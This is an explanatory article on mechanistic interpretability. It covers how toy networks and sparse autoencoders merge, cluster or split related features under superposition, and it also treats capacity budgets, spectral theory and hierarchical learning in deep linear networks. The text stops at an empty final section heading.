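# Feature splitting and clustering in neural networks: toy-model evidence on the granularity of learned features

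## Features, superposition and two kinds of capacity

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as a photograph containing a dog or a sentence being in French. Depending on how much room the network has for them, related features such as "dog" and "poodle" may share one internal unit, occupy two units that lie close together, or be represented completely separately. "Clustering" and "feature splitting" are two of the names for these outcomes.

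Feature splitting and clustering are topics in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by breaking its internal workings into parts. If researchers find more parts every time they increase a setting in their method, either the setting reveals finer parts that already existed or the method creates some of them. The evidence comes mainly from two kinds of experiment. In toy models, researchers train very small networks on invented data, so they know the true features in advance. They don't know the true features of real language models, and many use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to estimate them.

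### Activations as vectors, features as directions

Each neuron in a network layer outputs one number for a given input, so a layer of m neurons produces a list of m numbers, called the layer's activation vector. This vector is also a point in an m-dimensional space.

Some neurons respond to a single feature, such as the neurons in vision networks that reliably detect curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a page) and Korean text.

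Much of the field assumes instead that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a direction can run across many neurons at once. On this picture the activation vector is a sum,

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take as an example a headline about Novak Djokovic overwhelming Rafael Nadal to win Wimbledon. Its vector would be a "tennis" direction plus a "Djokovic" direction plus a "decisive victory" direction and so on, with a huge number of other directions multiplied by zero. This is the linear representation hypothesis. One of the older pieces of evidence for it comes from word vectors, where taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen".

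If features are directions, a neuron can be polysemantic even when the features are not crowded. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Crowding therefore depends on the angle between directions, and the behaviour of single neurons is a poor guide to that angle.

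### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature, so features at right angles don't affect each other's readings. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that an active feature changes the reading of any other feature whose direction is not at right angles to its own.

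Two facts limit the interference between features. First, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, so a wide layer can hold a great many directions that overlap only slightly. Second, most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs (most sentences have nothing to do with poodles, for example), and a feature causes no interference when it is absent.

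The smallest worked example, from Shi and colleagues, represents two features in one dimension. Each feature is present (value 1) with probability p and absent (value 0) otherwise, independently of the other. The model stores the single number h = x₁ − x₂ and estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), where the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These estimates are exactly right unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both look absent. At p = 0.05, that happens on average once in 400 inputs. The expected squared error is 2p², or 0.005, whereas giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as absent has an error of p, or 0.05. Sharing the dimension makes the error ten times smaller in this case, but the advantage disappears at p = 0.5. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout explains at most half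 of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

The definition of superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires both that feature directions overlap and that some decoder can recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. Whether a decoder can do this depends on which features are active together. For example, if three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, a ReLU decoder can perfectly recover any one that is active alone. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

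### The toy model

The toy experiments mostly start from a design by Elhage and colleagues. The input is a list x of n numbers, and each number simply *is* a feature, by decree. Each one is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value, uniform between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity: at S = 0.9, any given feature is absent nine times in ten. A matrix W with m rows and n columns squeezes the input into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n. The i-th column of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that feature i gets. The network then has to rebuild its input from h, using the same matrix transposed, a bias b and a ReLU:

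x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over inputs and features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Doubling a feature's importance doubles the cost of getting it wrong. The number m is the hidden width, and it is the only room the network has.

Written out for a single feature, the quantity that enters the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

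with the sum running over every other feature j. The leading term is the signal and the sum is the interference. When feature i is absent and the interference is negative, the ReLU removes it at no cost. Small positive interference needs a negative bias to cancel it, and that bias shaves something off the true signal as well.

In a run with five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the network keeps more features as sparsity increases. When the features are dense, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, in a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two features. The ReLU sets the negative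 readings to zero, and the bias has to cancel the positive readings on the neighbours.

Without the ReLU, the toy network is linear and does essentially the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA), a long-established statistical method. PCA finds the direction along which a set of data points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the top m directions gives the most accurate m-dimensional linear summary of the data. The linear network never benefits from storing more than m features.

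The toy model is useful because we can inspect W directly to see whether two features have one direction or two, and measure the angle between them. Unlike real features, however, the toy model's features are independent and differ only in importance, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what generalises to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a trained language model, a researcher can record as many activation vectors h as she likes but has no list of features and no W that maps them to directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate model that tries to work backwards from the recordings. It has an encoder and a decoder:

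z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + d

The encoder turns h into a long list z of non-negative numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of D, one per latent, each scaled by its latent's value. Ideally, the columns of D match the network's own feature directions and the entries of z match the strengths of those features.

Accurate rebuilding is not enough to bring that about. There are usually far more latents than dimensions, so endless combinations of columns add up to the same h. The training loss therefore has a second part:

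‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty on activity in z)

A common penalty is L1, the sum of all the latent activations, but it also pushes the activations of good latents below their proper size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and allowing exactly K active latents per input. Researchers report the average number of active latents per input as L0. Both the L1 penalty and TopK rest on the assumption that real features are sparse, so a sparse description of h should be a description in terms of real features.

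A latent is one learned unit of the tool used to study the network, and researchers hope to find out whether it matches anything the network represents. Many papers call latents "features" too, which tends to hide that this match is an assumption.

### Hidden width and dictionary size

The number of latents in an SAE is its dictionary size, which is chosen by the person who trains it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call this choice subjective. "Capacity" in this literature can therefore mean either the hidden width of the network or the dictionary size of the SAE used to study it afterwards, though Shi and colleagues list seven meanings.

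Bricken and colleagues studied one layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. The network stayed the same while the dictionary size varied 256-fold. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of the work, describes the number of learned features as a "knob" for the resolution at which one sees the model. It is natural to read the results this way, with larger dictionaries showing finer detail in the network, but a dictionary can also produce patterns that are not in the network.

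SAE-style training can favor a dictionary with far more latents than the data has features. Shi and colleagues recount a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so that the true number of features was two. They then compared the best possible dictionary of two latents with a random dictionary of 1,000. The large dictionary had a lower, and therefore better, score on the training objective, which combines error and sparsity, at every penalty weight up to about 7. Yet nearly all of its latents correspond to nothing in how the data was generated.

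Merging is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a small dictionary has a single latent for both dogs and poodles. The SAE may have had too few latents and blended two directions that the network represents separately. Or the network may use one direction for both, in which case the single latent is correct. We can't distinguish these cases by reconstruction error alone. In a toy model we can check W, but in a language model we need other evidence about the network.

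None of this shows that the finer latents of large dictionaries are artefacts. Peng and colleagues argue that a network could have a fixed list of features, and that larger dictionaries would uncover more of it. But when latents merge or separate because the dictionary size changed, that may be a fact about SAEs, whereas features merging or separating because the hidden width changed is a fact about networks.

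### Animal, dog, poodle

One family of concepts can illustrate five phenomena that are easy to confuse. Every poodle is a dog, and every dog is an animal. "Dog" is a parent feature and "poodle" is its child, because "poodle" is never active without "dog".

Collapse happens in the network, when a very narrow layer represents "dog" and "poodle" along the same direction. Later layers can then detect that the input involves a dog, but not whether it is a poodle. In the 2022 toy model, when two features a and b tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores (a + b)/√2 and discards (a − b)/√2, the part that would distinguish them.

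Clustering is also a property of the network's own geometry. The concepts "animal", "dog" and "poodle" keep separate directions at small angles to one another, well away from "invoice". These directions interfere a good deal, but a poodle raises the reading for "dog", which is correct because a poodle is a dog. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive. Unlike in collapse, the concepts remain distinct.

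Feature splitting takes place in the dictionary. For example, a small SAE has a latent that fires on all dogs, while a larger one has latents for poodles, terriers and sheepdogs but none for dogs in general. The sparsity penalty is one reason. With separate latents for "animal", "dog" and "poodle", a poodle activates all three, but a single poodle latent can replace them if its decoder column is the sum of their directions. The general concept is still represented, because its direction is part of every breed's decoder column. Bussmann and colleagues note the same of a "punctuation mark" latent that is replaced by latents for commas, periods and question marks.

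Sometimes the dog latent remains as the dictionary grows, but it fires on terriers and sheepdogs and not on poodles, because the poodle latent now represents the "dog" direction for those inputs. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It is a worse failure than splitting for anyone who wants a dog detector, because the inputs that activate the latent most strongly are all dogs, and looking at them doesn't reveal that it misses poodles.

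Composition needs features that vary independently, as coat colour and breed roughly do. "Dog" and "poodle" do not, because every poodle is a dog. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for breeds can describe nine kinds of dog, with two latents active for each. A bigger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "black poodle", and then only one needs to be active at a time. Leask and colleagues give the same example with colours and shapes, comparing six latents with nine.

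A composed latent can be hard to tell from a split one. A "black poodle" latent can be described as a narrower kind of "poodle" or as a combination of "black" and "poodle". The right description depends on whether the network represents colour and breed separately, which the dictionary does not show.

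## Correlated features in the 2022 toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues used independent features in most of their toy-model experiments, but a few experiments used features that tend to occur together. There, the trained networks placed related features at right angles, side by side, or along one shared direction, depending on how many dimensions were available and how often the features were active.

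### Fractions of a dimension

Independent features give the baseline, and their behaviour is already odd. The authors trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, with every feature equally important and equally sparse, and repeated this at many levels of sparsity. To measure how much room each feature got, they defined its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features including i itself. The numerator is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is roughly the number of features that share the line along which wᵢ points. A feature with a line to itself has D = 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions each have D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each of the other two directions adds (−1/2)² = 1/4 to the denominator, so D = 1/1.5 = 2/3.

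One might expect these values to slide smoothly downwards as sparsity rises and the network packs in more features. Instead they bunch at a few fractions, and each fraction belongs to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

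Larger arrangements tend to consist of these small ones, set at right angles to one another. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an opposite pair, with the pair lying on the axis through the triangle's centre, perpendicular to its plane. The three features in the triangle each have D = 2/3, the two in the pair each have D = 1/2, and the two groups do not interfere with each other.

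When features are unequal, the shapes they form distort before they break. "Toy Models of Superposition" starts with five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, which form a regular pentagon. As one feature is made rarer, its neighbours move closer to it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon abruptly changes into two pairs of opposite features, and the network no longer represents the fifth.

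Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model at a larger scale, on 10,000 independent features with an average of 50 active per input. Although the features were statistically identical, narrow networks gave some of them directions of ordinary length and the rest directions of nearly zero length. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. That width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E the average number active at once. When features differ in frequency, the more frequent ones tend to get directions first. So extra width lets the network represent independent features that were missing before, and the account does not involve merging.

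### Features that switch on together

For the correlated experiments, Elhage and colleagues grouped features into sets. They give the example of an image classifier with one set of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). A single random draw determines whether all the features in a correlated set are on or off. When they are on, each takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are off with probability S, and otherwise exactly one, picked at random, is on.

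"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports training several small networks with two hidden dimensions, where the feature directions are easy to draw. When the features came in two correlated pairs, the features in each pair ended up at right angles, whereas those in anticorrelated pairs ended up opposite each other.

Placing two features in opposite directions does no harm if they never occur together, because their signals never cancel. For correlated features it would be about the worst choice, since any overlap between them does damage every time both are active. An overlap between "fur" and "windows" matters only on the rare inputs that contain both. It is therefore better for features to overlap with those they rarely occur with than with those they are correlated with.

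When three correlated pairs shared the same two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. "Toy Models of Superposition" notes that six independent features would not form a hexagon, and the angles suggest why. In a regular hexagon of unit vectors, neighbours are 60° apart, so an active feature produces a reading of half its own strength on each neighbour. That reading is a false alarm if the neighbour is absent, but a feature's companion is active at the same time, so the error only affects how strong the companion looks. This is the constructive interference described in the previous section. The neighbour on the other side belongs to a different pair, and the two companions' effects on it partly cancel, because one raises its reading by half that companion's strength and the other lowers it by half its own.

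The paper calls the overall pattern an "order of preferences". The model places correlated features at right angles when possible, and otherwise as close together as it can. If there is too little room for either, it merges them. Anticorrelated features overlap, pointing in opposite directions when possible.

The tendency towards right angles is strong and persists in larger networks. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten hidden dimensions, each set on its own forms an almost perpendicular set of axes for the whole space, and the two sets share that space. In a run with two sets of three features in three dimensions, the network found a crude solution resembling PCA early in training, but ended with the features arranged as an octahedron, each opposite a member of the other set. The authors call such an arrangement a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If real networks have them too,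 a slice of data narrow enough to activate only one set would involve hardly any superposition, and a simple tool like PCA would be legitimate there. They add that this would not be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold on all inputs.

In the toy model, features that occur together get directions that are further apart when there are enough dimensions, and close together only when there aren't. This fits poorly with the intuition that related concepts have similar directions. If the directions for "poodle" and "terrier" are close together in a language model with thousands of dimensions, either the model has too few dimensions to separate them or something besides co-occurrence is drawing them together.

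### Three pairs, from sparse to dense

The clearest demonstration of merging uses the same three pairs in two dimensions. Both members of a pair are always on or off together, and only the frequency of the pairs changes. The approximate results were:

| Share of inputs on which a pair is on | Learned arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
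| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to PCA |

The pairs merge one at a time, so between the extremes a single network represents some pairs as two features and others as one, even though all three pairs are statistically alike in the data. Such a network has four or five directions, and counting them would reveal very little about the number of features in the data.

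PCA merges every pair here because the sum of two paired features varies more than their difference. For a pair a and b that is on no more than half the time, (a + b)/√2 has four to seven times the variance of (a − b)/√2. There are three sums and only two dimensions, so no dimension is left for a difference. Prieto and colleagues say the collapse occurs because all the principal components in this set-up carry significant variance. They contrast this with text, where a few components account for most of the variance.

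A rough calculation with idealised shapes, which is not from the paper, suggests why frequency matters even though the correlation within each pair is complete throughout. It compares the hexagon with three merged directions 120° apart. When only one pair is on, the hexagon can reduce the expected squared error to about 0.04, against 0.08 for the merged version, because it preserves some information about which member is stronger. When two pairs are on at once, the hexagon does worse than the merged version because some of its directions are exactly opposite and cancel. This overlap is very rare when the pairs are rare and becomes common as they become more frequent, which favours the merged version.

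### Two features and one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension, can be worked out by hand. This arithmetic is also an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. We set the biases to zero and, as before, give each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1. Inputs with neither feature on add nothing to the loss, so we can ignore them. Let c be the share of the remaining inputs on which both features are on.

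Giving both features the weight 1/√2 merges them. The hidden value is then (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and both outputs equal the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2.

- If only one feature is on, with strength x, both outputs are x/2. The squared error is x²/4 + x²/4 = x²/2. The average of x² is 1/3, so this costs 1/6.
- If both are on, each output misses by half the difference between them. The squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which averages 1/12.

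The expected cost of merging is therefore

(1 − c)/6 + c/12

The weights 1 and −1 represent the two features in opposite directions, so the hidden value is x₁ − x₂, as in the previous section's example.

- If only one feature is on, the network reproduces it exactly, at no cost.
- If both are on, the stronger one comes out as the difference and the weaker one as zero. Each output misses by the strength of the weaker feature, and the total squared error averages 1/3.

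The expected cost of opposing them is therefore

c/3

Setting the two losses equal gives c = 0.4. Below that, opposed directions are better, and above it, merging is better. Two features that are never active together have zero loss when opposed, and two that are always active together have four times as much loss when opposed as when merged. Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of (1 + c)/6, which is never lower than that of the better arrangement. The threshold isn't very sensitive to the choice of weights, moving only to about 0.41 if the opposed weights can grow beyond 1.

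With a second hidden dimension, each feature gets its own axis, and the network reproduces both exactly for any value of c. Widening the network thus replaces one merged direction with two separate ones, even though the data haven't changed. There is no intermediate stage in which the two directions are close together, because two dimensions are enough for two features.

Two features can merge without being correlated if both are on often enough. If they are independent and each is on with probability p, then c = p/(2 − p), which passes 0.4 when p is about 0.57. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found this in an exact solution of the two-feature case without biases, which Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper. When sparsity is low and both features are important, the best weights are both close to 1/√2, which McGrath called the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied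 that they hadn't realised it could happen without correlation. The switch between opposed and merged weights appears to be a jump, and some settings have two competing minima, so training can settle on the worse one.

The original paper mapped the same two-feature case by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Its map has three regions: the network leaves out the extra feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features as opposites. McGrath added the merged region to this map.

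"Dog" and "poodle" are an asymmetric version of this case, since the child is never on without the parent, and c is then the share of dogs that are poodles. Equal weights are no longer the best way to merge the two features. If half of all dogs are poodles, the best shared direction has weights of about 0.88 for "dog" and 0.47 for "poodle". Every dog, poodle or not, then gives a "poodle" reading about half as strong as its "dog" reading. If only a tenth are poodles, the weight for "poodle" drops to about 0.08, and the shared direction is nearly a pure "dog" direction. Collapse between a parent and a child can therefore come in degrees, and when the child is rare among instances of the parent, it is hard to distinguish from ignoring the child.

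### Capacity as a budget

These outcomes can also be seen as the division of a fixed budget. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines the capacity of a feature by a formula that is algebraically the same as D. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their sum can't exceed the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature with a partial share, since otherwise moving capacity between them would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is above this shared level even at capacity 1, and gets nothing if its marginal benefit is below that level even at capacity 0.

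Whether features share dimensions depends on whether giving a feature more capacity brings diminishing or increasing returns. Diminishing returns favor spreading capacity across features, but when returns increase, splitting a dimension is wasteful, so each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues solve a particular case exactly. The network has to compute the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it has fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

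(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally big. The left-hand sum is the error in the strength of each feature. The right-hand sum is the error from overlap, since when two directions overlap, the output contains a product xᵢxⱼ that isn't in the target. A larger k makes getting strengths right matter more relative to avoiding overlap, which is why sparse features share dimensions.

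If k is 3 or less, features never share dimensions. For a feature that is on with probability p, with values spread evenly around zero, k = 1.8/p, so sharing requires p below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36. In that case, features with importance above a cut-off λ, set by the total budget, each get a full dimension. Features with importance between 2λ/35 and λ, a 17.5-fold range, share dimensions, and those below 2λ/35 get nothing.

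This explains why some features get a whole dimension while others get a fraction or none, but the solution depends on the features being independent. If xᵢ and xⱼ were correlated, their product would carry information about xᵢ² and xⱼ², and overlap would no longer be purely harmful.

Capacity also can't distinguish merged features from opposed ones, because the formula squares every overlap and so discards its sign. In the two-feature case, each feature has a capacity of exactly 1/2 in both arrangements. With three pairs in two dimensions, each feature has a capacity of 1/3 whether the features point in six directions, forming a regular hexagon, or the pairs have merged into three directions 120° apart.

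The model also differs from the original in its geometry. Scherlis and colleagues prove that whenever a network uses its whole budget, the features divide into blocks that don't interfere with one another. The networks of Elhage and colleagues often have many small blocks, the triangles and opposite pairs in the earlier table. In the squaring network, all the features that share capacity fall into one large block with no particular shape, so changing the architecture is enough to remove the polygons.

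### A spectral theory of the shapes

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present a theory that explains why the shapes in the original model are so regular. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, at hidden widths m from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In nearly all of them, the dimensionalities added up to almost exactly m, so the networks were using essentially all their hidden dimensions.

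The theory uses the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, which sums all the features' contributions to each direction in the hidden space. An eigenspace of F is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor, called its eigenvalue λ. Different eigenspaces are at right angles to one another.

The main theorem is that if the budget is fully used, every feature lies entirely inside one eigenspace. The proof compares Dᵢ with the leverage score, a standard measure of how much one feature contributes to the space that all the features span. (Fred Zhang, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, had earlier pointed out the connection in a comment on the 2022 paper.) Leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions in use, and Dᵢ is never larger than the leverage score of feature i. If the Dᵢ add up to m, each must therefore equal its leverage score, which is possible only if F stretches the whole feature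 by a single factor.

Features therefore divide into groups, one per eigenspace. The groups don't interfere with each other, and each covers its own eigenspace evenly, forming what mathematicians call a tight frame. Within a group, Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²/λ. For unit vectors, λ is 3/2 for a triangle and 2 for an opposite pair, which recovers the fractions 2/3 and 1/2. All the shapes in the 2022 paper are tight frames.

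The theorem makes no assumption about the data, so it also applies to networks trained on correlated features, provided they use their whole budget. But F still can't distinguish some arrangements of features. Reversing a feature's direction leaves F unchanged, and F is the same, apart from an overall scale, for the regular hexagon and the three merged pairs. Distinguishing them requires WᵀW, the table of overlaps between individual features, which Ivanov and colleagues also use to identify exact shapes. They have verified only in toy models that networks use the whole budget, and they note that their results are so clean partly because the toy model is an autoencoder. Even in that model, a few features spread over several eigenspaces at high sparsity.

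The same paper distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Interference is incidental if features share dimensions merely because they rarely occur together, like "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". It is structural if the arrangement reflects a relationship between the features, as a triangle might for rock, paper and scissors. But the 3,200 networks formed regular shapes even though they learned from independent features, so finding three directions in a triangle is not evidence that the three concepts are related.

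Training several networks separately is a better test, because they should arrive at similar arrangements if the arrangement reflects the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports this comparison for networks with one direction per class. For each type of input correlation, the researchers trained ten networks, computed the cosine similarities between all the class directions in each, and correlated these similarities across every pair of networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average correlation between networks was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.80 for inputs with what the paper calls global correlation. With six classes in two dimensions, the averages were 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92. Correlations in the data therefore do constrain which features end up near each other, as Elhage and colleagues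 had predicted, but with only pairwise correlations, much of the arrangement still varies between training runs.

### Limits of the set-up

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that some of this might be peculiar to their model, and thought some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true". They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but called the geometric results much more uncertain and said they were far from a comprehensive theory for features that aren't uniform. The experiments with correlated features are representative examples rather than a systematic survey. Networks with two hidden dimensions are also hard to train well, and in the initial experiments with three pairs, the occasional merged pair was a failure of optimisation. Two of the researchers later added that cleaner shapes often emerge when more features have to fit into the available space and when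 training lasts longer.

The correlations are simple, because features in a set share only an on/off switch in each experiment. There are no overlapping sets, no parent and child features, and no features whose strengths rise and fall together. Words in real text have all of these. The task is also simple, because the model only has to reproduce each feature at its own output. Nothing in the model corresponds to two features being useful for the same later step, as "poodle" and "terrier" might both make "leash" a likely next word.

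## Coarse categories dividing into finer ones in deep linear networks

Elhage and colleagues compared some of their training runs to an older toy model, in which broad categories divide into narrower ones during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) presented that model in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain why children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before fine ones. Unlike Elhage and colleagues' 2022 model, theirs uses hierarchical data, in which related items share some of the properties that the network has to predict.

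### One mode at a time

Each input is an item, such as a canary. A matrix W¹ turns it into a hidden vector h, and a second matrix W² turns h into a prediction for each property, such as "can fly". The paper calls these properties "features", but they are outputs, not directions inside the network. The network has no ReLU, so it is linear and a single matrix could make the same predictions, but using two changes the course of training.

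The network has to learn a table of items and their properties. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any such table into a sum of simple patterns, called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among items with a contrast among properties. For example, one mode might link "animals versus plants" to "moves versus has roots". A mode's singular value s measures how much of the table that mode accounts for.

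Saxe and colleagues solved the training process exactly for uncorrelated inputs, very small initial weights and a low learning rate. Each mode then develops almost independently of the others. Its strength in the network, a, starts near zero and follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. The strength is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it, and each weight grows in proportion to the other. While both are tiny, neither grows much. The strength therefore stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly, and levels off at s. Starting from a strength of ε, it comes within ε of its final value after a time of about

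(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm varies little, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and the network learns the strongest modes first. With only one weight matrix, the factor 1/s disappears and all modes take about the same time to learn.

### Four items and seven properties

The paper's smallest dataset has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One property belongs to all of them. The two animals can move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own, namely flying, swimming, bark or petals. Counting the properties that each pair of items shares gives a similarity matrix:

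| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squares of the singular values, and each can be computed from a single row. The eigenvector that treats all four items alike has eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The one that sets animals against plants has eigenvalue 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The two that set the canary against the salmon and the oak against the rose each have eigenvalue 3 − 2 = 1.

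The singular values are therefore about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. With ε = 0.0001, the formula above gives learning times of 3.8τ for the first mode, 5.6τ for the second and 9.2τ for the last two. In a network with one weight matrix, the times would be 10.2τ, 9.8τ and 9.2τ, so the stronger modes would not be learned first.

Once the network has learned the first mode, it predicts the average item for every input, with a value of 0.5 for moving and 0.25 for flying. The second mode separates the animals from the plants, so both animals get 1 for moving and 0.5 for flying. Only the last two modes distinguish the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. As a result, the prediction that a salmon can fly rises from 0 towards 0.5 before it falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it to young children's belief that worms have bones.

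The hidden vectors divide in the same order. The paper's formula for them implies these cosine similarities (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle):

| Modes learned | Squared error left, out of 12 | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| First two | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The canary and the salmon share a direction until the last stage. Even then they stay closer to each other than to the plants, although the simulated network had 16 hidden units, more than enough to put all four items at right angles. In the 2022 toy model, features that occur together move to right angles when there are enough dimensions. The items here never occur together, but their shared properties keep their directions close. So clustering doesn't necessarily mean that a network is short of dimensions.

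The geometry depends on the small initial weights. When Saxe and colleagues trained networks from large initial weights, the networks learned to make the same predictions but had different similarities between their hidden vectors.

### Width in place of time

A hidden layer with k units can represent at most k modes, and the error is lowest when it represents the k strongest. The table above therefore also describes narrow networks at the end of training. With one hidden unit, the network treats all four items alike. With two, it separates animals from plants. With three, it can represent only one of the two weakest modes, which are equally strong, or a mixture of them. It can therefore separate the two animals, separate the two plants, or partly separate both pairs, and the squared error is 1 in each case. With four, it separates every item.

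Stopping a wide network early thus has the same effect as training a narrow one to the end. The order in which categories divide resembles the splitting of latents in a growing dictionary, but here the network itself changes. The broader category remains after the division because the canary's final vector is the sum of a part common to all items, a part common to animals, and a part that distinguishes the canary from the salmon.

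### Why coarse usually comes first

The order in this example also holds for more than four items. Saxe and colleagues generated data from a branching tree, with items at the tips. Each property starts at the root with a value of +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so items that separated recently have more in common. They proved that the singular values decrease with each level down the tree, so the network always learns broader divisions before narrower ones. If every branch point has the same number of branches, the learning time grows exponentially with depth.

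The order in which the network learns distinctions depends on the correlations in the data. If birds and fish tend to have opposite properties, the network can learn "bird versus fish" before "animal versus plant". In a balanced tree that divides in two at every level, this happens only if birds resemble fish less than they resemble plants.

The modes themselves can also change. Saxe and colleagues added one property to the four-item dataset, bright colouring, which the canary and the rose share. The eigenvalues become about 8.2, 3, 1.8 and 1. The animal–plant contrast remains, but the third mode now separates the two bright items from the two dull ones, and the fourth separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose. The salmon is therefore grouped differently even though its own properties haven't changed. One added property could do this because the two weakest modes originally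 had equal singular values, so any mixture of them described the data equally well. This makes a list of modes an unreliable list of the network's features, at least where singular values are close together.

### Training runs with superposition

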